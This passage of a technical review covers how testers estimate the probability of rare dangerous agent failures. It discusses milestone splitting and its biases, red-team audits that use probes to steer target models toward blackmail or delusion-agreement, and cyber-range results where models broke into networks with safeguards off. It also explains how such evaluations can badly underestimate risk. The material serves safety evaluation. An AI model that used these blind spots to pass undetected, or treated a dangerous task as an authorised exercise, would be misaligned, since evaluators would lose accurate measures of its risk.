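| Puzzle trail through folders | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Quantities of freon | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales in a data file | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Secret Santa deduction | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging a script | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
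| Marathon pace to the Moon | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Modifying a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Fibonacci number | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the method worked well. Only one task, modifying a program twice, fell outside its interval, and that result depends on a single success in 100 runs. A true success rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

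Under outcome grading, seven of the ten observed rates were above the upper limit, and all ten were above the milestone estimate. Two of the seven, for the marathon and Collatz tasks, were close enough to the limit that chance could explain the difference, since a rate measured from 100 runs is uncertain by about four percentage points. Chance cannot plausibly explain the result for the puzzle trail, where the agent succeeded in 79% of runs and the upper limit was under 48%.

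Both gradings use the same runs, so the difference between them is the number of completions that the method misses. Leaving out these completions is called exclusion bias. Agents reached the correct final answer in 582 runs across the ten tasks. In 121 of those runs, about one in five, they had got a milestone wrong, left it out or submitted it out of order. The puzzle trail and the freon task account for 33 of the 121 each.

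The ratios in most rows are modest because the agents completed most of these tasks fairly often. An estimate of 39%, for example, can be too low by at most a factor of 2.6. The rarest task has the largest ratio, with an estimate of 0.1% against an observed 3%, though three successes are weak evidence for a factor of 30. We can expect larger ratios for rare events because routes outside the listed steps can account for a larger share of completions. Suppose the listed route has five steps and the agent can also reach the goal by a lucky guess, with probability 1%. If the agent passes each step 80% of the time, the guess accounts for about 3% of completions. If it passes each step 10% of the time, the listed route has a probability of one in 100,000 and the guess accounts for 99.9% of completions.

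Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse in realistic work. Someone fixing a large codebase can often start with any of several bugs, and a crossword can be filled in almost any order, so a prescribed sequence rules out many good solutions.

The method did what it promised for the variance. With N runs per milestone compared with N complete runs, Højmark and colleagues show that the variance of the product is never larger. If the true rate p is the product of step rates p1 to pn, the comparison comes down to

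(1/p1 − 1) + (1/p2 − 1) + … + (1/pn − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

For a task with a 1% success rate, made of two steps at 10% each, the left side is 18 and the right side is 99, so splitting cuts the standard error by more than half. For the doubling task, which has eight steps and an overall success rate of 96%, both sides are about 0.04, so splitting barely reduces the standard error.

As in the disk-space example, a tester could remove the exclusion bias by letting runs continue past a missed milestone and counting their successes. On the puzzle trail, a third of all runs succeeded in a way the milestones ruled out, so even a small sample would have shown the problem. Højmark and colleagues also found severe underestimates with a companion method called expert best-of-N. They recommend drawing on the literature on rare-event sampling, including weighted ensemble, a form of splitting that groups prefixes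 into bins.

### What a record of no successes can certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "clean sheet" for a test result in which the agent never passes any milestone. They ask what a tester can certify from a clean sheet about a campaign, meaning many repeated attempts by an agent after deployment. Their work is mathematical and they ran no agents, but they state the assumptions behind the milestone method unusually precisely.

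The model is a chain of k milestones that the agent must pass in order. Each attempt at a milestone uses up one unit of a budget, B. A success moves the agent to the next milestone, and an unsuccessful attempt may cost it some or all of its earlier progress. The certificate then depends on these assumptions:

- The agent can't skip a milestone, and no alternative route to the goal exists.
- Whatever has happened so far in the campaign, the chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than the chance measured in the test.

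The second assumption is that the chance measured from a prepared state also holds for states the agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the test does not check it.

In the "Implement paper" record, all ten runs at each of the four milestones were unsuccessful. The goal is to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task during a campaign. If all four milestones have the same success rate p, the chance of forty unsuccessful runs is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%, so the record can't rule out a success rate as high as 8.8% at each milestone.

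Suppose first that every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call full reset. The agent then needs four successes in a row to complete the task. A campaign of B attempts has B − 3 places where such a run could start, and each has a probability of at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. The sum of these probabilities is an upper bound on the chance of completing the task, and it stays below 1% for B up to 169. A computer-assisted proof that tracks the chain exactly extends this limit to 185.

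Now suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, perhaps because it saved a password or left a half-built server running. It then needs four successes in total, spread over any of its attempts, and a tester can certify only 10 attempts from the same record. At 169 attempts, an agent with an 8.8% chance per attempt would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time. The forty test runs are identical in the two cases, so a tester who reports them omits the most important fact by not saying what the agent loses after an unsuccessful attempt.

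The certified budgets change sharply with the length of the list, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show by varying one number at a time.

| Milestones | Unsuccessful runs at each | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, all progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Going from three milestones to six takes 30 more test runs and, under full reset, raises the certified budget from 8 attempts to more than 220,000. A tester can therefore get a very strong certificate by dividing a task into more milestones. The certificate is sound only if the agent must pass all six, and a tester who is tempted to add milestones is more likely to include an optional one.

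Even an unlikely alternative route can invalidate the result. Under full reset, the four-milestone record also certifies 166 complete trials, each of which ends at the first unsuccessful step or at completion. If the agent can also reach the goal by an unlisted route with a probability of one in 1,000 per trial, that route alone has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 166 trials, compared with the certified 1%. The forty milestone runs would not reveal this route if the tester only checked whether the agent passed the next milestone.

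The analysis also covers agents that keep their progress at some checkpoints and lose it between them. The budget then affects how the tester should divide test runs among the stretches of the task. If an agent would almost certainly finish one stretch in the time available, zeros from that stretch add very little, and it is most efficient for the tester to put nearly all the runs on the stretches that would still be hard.

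### One hidden cause behind every step

Even when an agent must pass every milestone, multiplying the step rates can give the wrong answer. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable, Z, that stays fixed for a whole campaign. With probability r, Z equals one and every attempt succeeds; otherwise every attempt fails. The agent has two milestones and two attempts, and it keeps its progress. The true probability of completion is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. Testing each milestone from a fresh start gives a rate of r for both, and multiplying them gives r².

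With r = 0.01, a tester who does 10,000 fresh runs at each milestone sees about 100 successes per milestone. The estimated probability is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, with a relative error of 14% by the usual formula. The true probability is one in 100, so the estimate is a hundred times too low, a gap of about 700 of its standard errors, even though the list includes every route.

Z could be the agent's reading of its situation. For example, in one trajectory in 100, the agent might decide early on that a dangerous task is an authorised exercise. In those trajectories it passes each of four milestones 90% of the time, and in all others it refuses at every step. It therefore completes the task with probability 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.66%. If the agent makes this decision afresh in each prepared state, the tester measures a pass rate of 0.9% at every milestone. Multiplying the four rates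 gives an estimate of about 0.0000007%, which is a million times too low.

Splitting avoids this error when it copies the agent's own prefixes, provided the copies preserve the hidden cause. In the two-milestone example, the 100 runs that pass the first milestone are exactly those with Z = 1. All copies continued from those runs pass the second milestone, so the product is 0.01 × 1. A copy inherits the hidden cause if it is in the text of the prefix, as the agent's decision about an authorised exercise probably would be. But the cause may be outside the text, for example in which of two model versions a server assigned to the session. A restarted copy may then be assigned the other version, which reintroduces the error.

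In splitting, the copies have on average the same value, given by the value function V, as the survivors they came from. A golden state replaces all the survivors with one prepared state that somebody else wrote. If that state's V is lower than the survivors' average, the estimate is too low by the same ratio, and if it is higher, the estimate is too high.

Starting from an expert's golden solution could make the next milestone easier or harder for the agent than starting from its own work. The expert may leave tidier notes and fewer broken files, which would make the next step easier. The golden solution may also hide how much of its allowance the agent would have used. Højmark and colleagues limited each run to 30 messages and carried the remainder forward, so an agent that had struggled with the first milestone had fewer messages left for the second. A tester who writes a golden state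 has to choose how many messages remain. Text that the agent did not write could also confuse it or make it more suspicious than its own work would.

Multiplying the milestones' success rates always gives too low an estimate when a shared cause helps with every step, but it can give too high an estimate when a cause helps with one step and hinders another. If half of all trajectories are cautious and can pass only the first milestone, and the other half are reckless and can pass only the second, each milestone has a 50% success rate from a fresh start. The product is 25%, but no trajectory completes the task.

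Testing the steps separately gains very little without some limit on shared causes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo on software that fails only if every one of its components fails. If the component failures may depend on each other in any way, failure-free tests of the components support no stronger claim than the same number of failure-free tests of the whole system. Passing every milestone in one run has the same logical structure. For forty unsuccessful milestone runs, the Bishop and Povyakalo bound is about 9%, close to the 8.6% limit for forty unsuccessful attempts at the whole task. Nearly all the reduction from about 9% to one in 2,700 comes from the assumption about what the steps share.

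If the agent passes at least some milestones, a tester can check for a shared cause by measuring the success rate on a later step from both the golden state and the agent's own surviving prefixes. If the two rates differ by more than chance allows, the golden state is a poor substitute, and the tester should use the rate from the agent's prefixes. The check can't be run on a clean sheet, because no prefixes survive.

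### Writing better milestones

The two assumptions suggest some practical rules. A milestone should describe a condition that every successful trajectory must meet. If a stage can be passed in several ways, the milestone should join them with "or". It should also describe a state of the world that a program can check, so the tester doesn't have to recognise a particular way of working.

The four milestones for the server task break the first two rules, as the next table shows.

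| First draft | A route it leaves out | Rewritten milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account with a hosting company | The agent uses an account that its operator already has | Hold a working login, from a new account or an existing one |
| Add a means of payment | The agent uses free trial credit | None, since payment is not necessary |
| Start a server and log in to it | The agent uses a server that is already running | Run a command on any outside machine |
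| Leave a program running that answers requests | None, since this is the goal itself | Unchanged, and counted whatever came before |

Even in the rewritten list, some steps may be unnecessary. The agent might persuade somebody else to run the program, without ever holding a login or running a command on an outside machine itself. Only the last step is certain to be necessary, because it defines the task.

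The same happens with the disk-space agent. Any trajectory that destroys the database must include an operation that erases or overwrites it, so that operation is a safe milestone. But it comes at the very end, when the agent has already done what was unlikely. Useful early milestones, such as listing the database directory, are the easiest for an agent to skip.

Removing doubtful milestones therefore avoids exclusion bias but increases the random error. If only three of the six disk-space milestones were necessary and the tester removed the others, each factor would become 0.01 and the relative error would rise from 23% to about 55%. A better option is to keep the doubtful milestones as hints, which can raise the progress score and so affect which prefixes the tester copies, but which a run doesn't have to reach for its final result to count. A missed route then causes apparent bias instead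 of exclusion bias.

Successful trajectories offer some evidence about which steps are necessary. *MileGPO* (2026) presents a way to train agents on long tasks using automatically identified milestones. The method treats any intermediate state that successful trajectories visit as a candidate, and scores it by combining how much more often trajectories through that state succeed, what share of successful trajectories pass through it, and how well connected it is to other states. A state that most successes share can be a useful training signal. But if a tester estimating a probability makes a state compulsory when only 90% of successes pass through it, the estimate leaves out the other tenth. The share of successes that pass through a state therefore matters most for estimation, and it should be 100%.

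Even if all 20 successful trajectories in a sample pass through a state, other routes could still account for up to 14% of successes at the usual 95% confidence level. And when the event is too rare to observe, the sampled successes must come from an easier version of the task or a more capable agent, where the most common routes may be different.

Successful trajectories can also have very little in common. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studies how agents drift away from the usual sequence of tools for a task, and mentions tasks that an agent can solve either by searching the web or by querying a service directly. The two routes share few tools, so the consensus path captures little of either. The paper suggests grouping the trajectories by route first. In a milestone list, those groups would become the branches of an "or".

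The probabilities of the branches then need to be added. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the same point about search time, which depends on the total probability of reaching any acceptable end state within a given number of steps. Suppose the server agent gets a login through a new account 1% of the time and through its operator's account 3% of the time, and either login leads to a running program 1% of the time. The first-draft list would give 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, even with perfect measurements. With the "or", the estimate is 0.04 × 0.01, four times as high.

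The branches of a milestone that uses "or" may not be equally promising. If a login through the operator's account leads to a running program ten times as often as a login through a new account, prefixes with very different values of V get the same score, and the estimate becomes noisier. The tester should record which branch each survivor took and check that the rarer branch has enough survivors to measure.

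### Milestones that a program can check

Programs can check milestones most easily in a simulated world. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in the video game Minecraft that uses simple rules to decide whether an agent has passed each milestone. Different rules check whether the agent holds enough of a certain item, whether it is near a location and facing it, whether it has entered a given area, and whether the number of objects in an area is above or below a threshold. These rules describe states, so they don't depend on how the agent reached them.

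The milestones form a graph instead of a single list. An arrow from one milestone to another means the agent must complete the first before the second, and milestones with no arrow between them can come in either order. Using such a graph would avoid part of the problem with crosswords and large codebases, as long as every arrow were correct. The benchmark also reports completion of the final goal separately from the share of milestones passed.

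Ju and colleagues compared the rules with human judgment on trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6. People watched each trajectory and rated the agent's performance from one to five. The average rating was close to 4 when every milestone was complete under the rules and below 3 when none was, which suggests that the rules track what people regard as progress.

For splitting, the trajectories with no completed milestones matter most, because a tester would discard them. With an average somewhere below 3, people may have seen real progress in some of these trajectories that no rule recorded. The averages don't show how many such trajectories there were, or whether any of those agents were on another route to the goal. Ju and colleagues had also removed the tasks with faulty milestones before making this comparison, so it covers only milestone lists that had already passed a human check.

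The results of that check are a warning to anyone writing milestones. Several language-model agents designed the tasks, scenes and rules together, with one responsible for the milestones and another for checking the structure. They could test the rules in the game before submitting them. Human reviewers then accepted a task only if the graph was well formed, the quality was at least 4 out of 5 and every rule matched its intended step.

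| Steps in the task | Accepted, several agents | Accepted, single agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% |
| 3 | 69% | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | 27% |
| All tasks | 78% | 44% |

The decline in the first column is about what we would see if each step had a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault, since 0.9⁴ is 66%. The reviewers also rejected tasks for reasons other than faulty milestones, so the true fault rate for milestones alone may be lower. Still, longer lists were much more likely to contain a mistake, and the milestone method looks most precise when the lists are long. These were also short tasks in a game with clear rules, where a program can read the whole state of the world. On a real server, the tester would first have to decide which files, accounts and connections to inspect.

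### A network with no planted way in

Tests of hacking ability show how hard it can be to list milestones beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI says that experts build these networks and arrange the vulnerabilities into sequential attack chains. The designers of such a range therefore know at least one complete route through it and can turn its stages into milestones.

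AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from AISI's hardest range to date, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack path. According to AISI, both OpenAI models found their own paths and broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

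These results show that agents can now complete a long and dangerous task by routes that the test's builders did not lay out. A milestone list for Zero Energy written before these runs would have been a guess about where the weaknesses were. The results do not measure exclusion bias, however. The two models succeeded every time, so naive Monte Carlo was adequate and there was no need to multiply small probabilities.

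The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any attempt. A tester would want to know whether such a model's true success rate is one in 100 or one in a million. Suppose the tester had guessed at four steps and recorded ten unsuccessful runs at each. The calculated limit on the rate would be below one in 2,700, as good as the record from "Implement paper". But the calculation assumes that no other route exists, and on a network with no planted route, the tester cannot cite the network's design to support that assumption.

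General milestones, such as being able to run commands on a machine that was out of reach at the start, would be safer. They describe states that many attacks share, and a program can check them however the agent got in. The tester could also read the stronger models' successful trajectories and add the routes they used. This would improve the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, only to the extent that its best chance lies along the same routes. A model that can't do the original security research needed for one attack may be more likely to get in by a simpler route that the stronger models had no reason to try.

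## Language-model judges scoring unfinished conversations

A milestone list only covers the routes its author thought of. A tester can instead ask a language model, called a judge, to grade each prefix, and use the grade as the progress score. A judge can read plans, scripts and conversations that no simple rule would match, so it might detect a route that nobody listed.

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) used judges this way for red-team audits. An auditor model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour in a target model. A judge grades the target's replies for one behaviour, such as blackmail or agreeing with a user's delusions. Each user message and its reply form a node. The auditor can try several messages after the same reply, so the nodes form a tree.

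### From judge scores to a probe

The judge grades every node from 0 to 100, and dividing by 100 gives a score r. To credit early turns that lead to bad behaviour later, Jao and Lampinen work backwards from the end of each branch. They define two values for a node s:

Expected: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (the average V of the nodes that follow s)

Max: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (the largest V among the nodes that follow s)

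The last node of a branch keeps its own score. The discount factor of 0.9 makes a score count 10% less for each turn that separates it from s. If the scores along a conversation are 0, 0 and 1, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first turn gets credit although nothing bad has happened yet. If a harmless node has two possible next turns, one ending the conversation with a score of 1 and the other with 0, its Expected value is 0.45 and its Max value is 0.9.

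They then train a probe to predict these values from the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe averages one layer's activations over the node and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum, and each combination of behaviour and model size has its own probe.

The probes guide a beam search that keeps four conversations at a time. At each turn, the auditor writes two possible next messages for each conversation, the target answers all eight, and the search keeps the four with the highest scores. After 12 turns the target has written 96 replies. Jao and Lampinen compared the probes with random selection and with a Claude Opus 4.8 judge that forecasts how each conversation will go. They also ran Petri, an existing audit tool in which the auditor decides when to back up and try something else, with the same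 token budget. Each method had ten attempts at each of 18 behaviours. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge scored the nodes in each audit, and the table gives the average of each audit's highest score.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
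| Beam search, Max probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain over Petri came from the beam search itself, which added 0.15 to 0.24 even with random selection. Selecting with the probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. The judge did about as well as the probes but needed 288 extra model calls per audit, and at 27B its advantage over random selection could have been due to chance. These behaviours were not rare under this auditor, since random selection scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that the scores are useful for ranking conversations, but it doesn't show that they would work for an event with a probability of one in a million.

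A well-behaved target gives a probe few bad examples to learn from. Jao and Lampinen worked around this by reusing conversations and judge scores from audits of the small 4B model. They ran the text through a larger model and trained the probe on that model's activations. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes did as well as probes trained on the models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection. The training values still describe how conversations with the 4B model developed, so they would not cover a route that only the larger model takes.

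### How bad so far, and how likely to end badly

Jao and Lampinen gave their judges two different rubrics, one for grading the audits afterwards and one for choosing conversations during the search.

| | Grading afterwards | Choosing during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How strongly do the replies so far show the behaviour or move towards it? | How strongly will the target show the behaviour in the coming turns? |
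| Score of 0 | No sign of it, or a firm refusal | Firm resistance, with the behaviour very unlikely later |
| Score of 100 | The behaviour is clear and complete | The behaviour is already complete, or clearly about to appear |

Suppose the disk-space agent lists the database directory and proposes deleting it, then reads that the data are live and goes back to clearing caches. Its record looks alarming, but its chance of destroying the database is now close to zero. In another trajectory, the agent has written a clean-up script with an unchecked folder name but has not run it. Nothing bad has happened yet, but the chance of failure is 0.3%. A judge asked how bad things are so far would probably score the first trajectory higher. Splitting should copy the second, so the tester needs to ask the judge to forecast how likely the agent is to fail.

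A forecast of 40 could mean a 40% chance of serious misbehaviour or near certainty of something mild, so even a perfect answer to the forecasting question would not be the value function. The tester should define failure as a yes-or-no event and ask the judge for the probability of that event.

The probe's training values also differ from the value function because they add up scores over the whole conversation. Twelve turns that each score 0.3 give the first turn a value of 2.15, while eleven harmless turns followed by a score of 1 give it only 0.31. A probe trained on these values would score lasting mild misbehaviour higher than a single serious failure at the end.

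The Expected formula gives the value function if the score is 1 for the failure and 0 for everything else, the discount is 1 instead of 0.9, and the average weights continuations by how often they occur. A discount of 0.9 would favour quick routes to failure. A 2% chance of failure ten turns from now would count as 0.007, less than the 0.009 for a 1% chance on the next turn.

### Finding a failure or estimating its probability

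The Max target measures how likely a conversation is to end in failure if somebody always chooses the next message most likely to cause it. Suppose one user message in 10,000 gives a 50% chance of failure and all the others are harmless. The Max value is about 0.5, but the probability of failure with ordinary users is 0.00005. In a second conversation, every possible message gives a 1% chance of failure, so failure with ordinary users is 200 times as likely as in the first. A tester estimating how often failure happens should therefore copy the second conversation, while an auditor looking for an example of failure should continue the first.

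Splitting is unbiased with any score that meets the earlier conditions, so a Max score would only make the estimate noisier, by causing the wrong conversations to be copied. Letting an auditor write the users' messages is a more serious problem, because those messages are part of the process whose failure rate the tester wants to know. If an auditor pushes towards blackmail for 12 turns, the tester measures the failure rate for conversations with that auditor, which could be thousands of times higher than the rate with ordinary users.

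In principle, the tester could correct for this by weighting each conversation by the probability that real users would send those messages, divided by the probability that the auditor would. Nobody knows the first probability for free text. Twist functions rely on similar weights, but for text that the model itself generates, where the probabilities are available. A more practical choice is to fix a source of user messages beforehand, such as a model trained on real conversations, and report the failure rate for that source.

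Another problem with beam search is that it keeps the best four of eight conversations without recording what share of the probability they represent. The fraction of its final conversations that show the behaviour therefore doesn't estimate a failure rate, even for the auditor's own messages.

### How well judges grade unfinished work

Few studies have asked a judge to forecast from a prefix alone. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 prefixes from each of four agent benchmarks, asking for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the agent would fail its task within three more steps. The table compares the judge's ranking of the prefixes with those of a monitor trained on the outcomes of earlier runs and a simple detector of unusual action patterns. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of prefixes that are close to failure.

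| Method | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| Anomaly detector | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.246 | 0.122 |
| Trained monitor | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.556 |

The judge was no better overall than the anomaly detector. But the three-step limit made its task harder, because it had to predict when a run would end as well as how. It also had no examples to learn from. A judge that had to predict only whether the run would eventually fail might do better.

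When failures are common, researchers can also check judges against the value function itself. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed trajectories and counted how often it went on to succeed. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per trajectory. They then showed the complete failed trajectories to four judges, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked each to identify the first mistake.

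At 66% of the steps the judges named, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. The judges picked the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. In one run, the chance fell from about 28% to zero when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the code. That step looks ordinary in a transcript. The judges tended to mark the later point where the agent stated or acted on its mistaken idea. Both GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in eight out of ten successful runs.

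Finding a single step is harder than ranking prefixes, and in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success declined gradually, with no one step accounting for most of the loss. Still, these judges had the advantage of seeing how the run ended, while a judge used for splitting sees only the prefix.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests which parts of the judge's task are hard. The researchers collected more than 67,000 human labels on the steps of agents using desktop computers. Their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each whole trajectory and answered four questions about every step. The table shows how closely the judge and an independent human reviewer each agreed with the human labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

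| Question about the step | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal achievable? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent had done, but much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was achievable, which is the question closest to a forecast. It called subgoals unachievable in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%, and more reasoning generally made this worse. A judge with the same tendency would overrate agents stuck on a route that cannot work.

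The most encouraging result comes from reasoning problems. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gave a model increasingly long parts of a correct solution and had it finish from each starting point. The average judge score of the finished attempts had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the model's real success rates across starting points, compared with 0.768 for a standard rubric. Without ties, these correlations would mean that about 93% and 88% of pairs were in the right order. But all the starting points lay on a single known route, and the judge graded finished attempts, so the result is little evidence of how well a judge can compare prefixes on different routes.

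### Copying the judge's errors

Splitting copies the highest-scoring prefixes, and some of them score highly only because the judge made a mistake. Suppose that real differences in progress and the judge's random errors follow bell curves of the same width. Then half of the top tenth's apparent lead over the average prefix is error, and their real lead is about 30% smaller than it would be with a perfect judge.

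Errors of this kind fade if the judge grades each new step afresh, because a lucky grade is unlikely to recur. Errors from misreading the text are more persistent. If the judge gives a harmless plan a high score because it contains the word "delete", all ten copies inherit the plan and probably the high score too. Repeating the grading reveals only random errors. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer three times on 19 of 20 trajectories, while OpenAI's older o3 did so on only 5. But GPT-6 Astra was also one of the judges that found mistakes in most of the successful runs.

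Long trajectories also have an unfair advantage, because splitting ranks a trajectory by the highest score it reaches. If each grade has an independent random error of 10 points, the highest of 50 grades will be about 22 points too high on average, and the highest of five about 12 points too high, even if the runs are equally harmless. Taking the median of three gradings, as Jao and Lampinen did, would reduce these errors by about a third.

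Noise in the judge's scores need not bias the estimate if a separate check decides what counts as failure. As long as the disk-space tester counts every trajectory that destroyed the database, regardless of its score, the judge affects only which trajectories get copied, not how likely each copy is to fail.

The unbiasedness theorem of Bréhier and colleagues assumes that the score is a fixed function of the state. A judge that may grade the same text differently each time meets this requirement if the tester saves the grade with the prefix and copies both together. The tester should not grade the copied prefix again, because a lower grade could put the copy below the level its parent had crossed.

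The judge must also grade each prefix without seeing what came next. Suppose one run in ten reaches a certain step and 1% of those runs go on to fail, so the true probability of failure is 0.001. A judge that reads finished runs might mark the step as dangerous only in the runs that failed, which would make the estimated probability of reaching it 0.001 instead of 0.1. Copies restarted from the step would still fail 1% of the time, so the estimated probability of failure would be 0.00001, a hundred times too low. Grading whole trajectories at once, as in *OSWorld-Pro*, therefore can't be used to choose where to restart copies.

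### Coarse scales and ties

A scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse for rare failures. The disk-space agent's chance of destroying the database is 0.001% after it crosses level 1, 0.01% after level 2 and 0.1% after level 3. A perfectly accurate judge answering in whole percentages would give 0 in all three cases, so splitting could not use the scores to select runs until level 4. The tester could ask the judge for an order of magnitude instead, such as one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, although none of the studies above tested judges on probabilities that small.

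*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a language model is trained with judge scores, a judge that gives every attempt at a problem the same score adds no information about which attempt is better. In adaptive splitting, such a judge would produce the complete tie described earlier, and the estimate would be zero.

Partial ties are easier to get wrong. Bréhier and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first discarded only the planned number of trajectories and kept the others that tied with them, which produced the 86-fold underestimate described earlier. The second also allowed tied trajectories to be parents of new copies, and the estimate was about half the true value. Both shortcuts can leave the level unchanged, so the algorithm takes extra steps, each of which multiplies the estimate by a fraction below one.

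Finer grades would not remove every tie, because a copy restarted from its parent's highest-scoring point may never score higher, in which case the two have the same maximum.

*Mobile-R1* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human graders on a five-level rubric for agents operating phones. The two gave the same grade to 21 of 30 trajectories and differed by one level on the other nine. That agreement may be good enough for training, but when splitting relies on only a few grades, a one-level difference can determine whether a trajectory is copied or dropped.

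Testers should also use fixed levels only with the judge they chose them for. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had two judges score the same 2,070 agent trajectories and found that the choice of judge affected the scores more than the ranking of the agent set-ups. A score of 70 may therefore be much easier or harder to reach with one judge than with another. Adaptive levels avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the trajectories.

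### Rubrics and the routes they leave out

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) graded agents' actions with a general risk rubric. The judge considers an action's immediate and later effects and scores its safety from 0 to 3 (safest), based on how likely and how severe the risks are. An agent passes only with a 3. To use this as a progress score, a tester would have to reverse the scale and score likelihood and severity separately, since a likely small loss and an unlikely disaster could get the same grade.

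A general rubric at least doesn't limit the judge to one route to failure. If the disk-space rubric covers any irreversible loss of data, a judge that can recognize how clean-up scripts go wrong may raise the score because of the script. The judge may miss the script, as the hand-written score did, if the rubric covers only whether the agent has found the database and planned to remove it.

But general knowledge may not be enough for a judge to spot risks in a full trajectory. Tang and colleagues gave models short descriptions of risky actions, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered, and the models recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases. When they read the full trajectories instead, the average fell to 78%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the test didn't measure false alarms because every example was risky. The drop still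 suggests that a tester might get better scores by having a model summarise the prefix before the judge grades it.

Instructions meant to make a judge more reliable can also make it miss a route to failure. Under the forecasting rubric in *Value Probes*, the judge should give high scores when the target is visibly softening, and should treat a pushy auditor facing a firm target as not predictive. This is sensible if models usually give way gradually. But a model that refuses nine times and then suddenly gives in would keep a low score until it failed, so splitting would rarely copy the conversations that lead to that failure.

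### When the same judge decides what counts as failure

No program can check whether a reply is manipulative or encourages a delusion, so a tester may let the judge decide that as well. Splitting then estimates how often the judge reports a failure:

P(report) = (share of real failures it catches) × P(failure) + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − P(failure))

Suppose the true probability of failure is one in a million, and the judge catches 90% of failures but raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless trajectories. The estimate will centre on about 11 in a million, and more than nine in ten of the reported failures will be false. Running more trajectories would reduce the spread of the estimate around 11 in a million but would not bring it closer to the true probability.

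A small test cannot rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to distort estimates of rare failures. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge told to check every step caught all the faults of four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Even so, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, which is 36,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that misclassifying even 10–15% of trajectories can substantially change the ranking of agents. Far smaller error rates can distort estimates of rare failures.

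A judge's catch rate also has to be compared with how often it flags correct runs. When Mohammadi showed the judge only the user's request and the final reply, it appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of the same faults. Those faults had not changed the reply, so the judge saw exactly what it would have seen in a correct run, and it flagged correct runs just as often.

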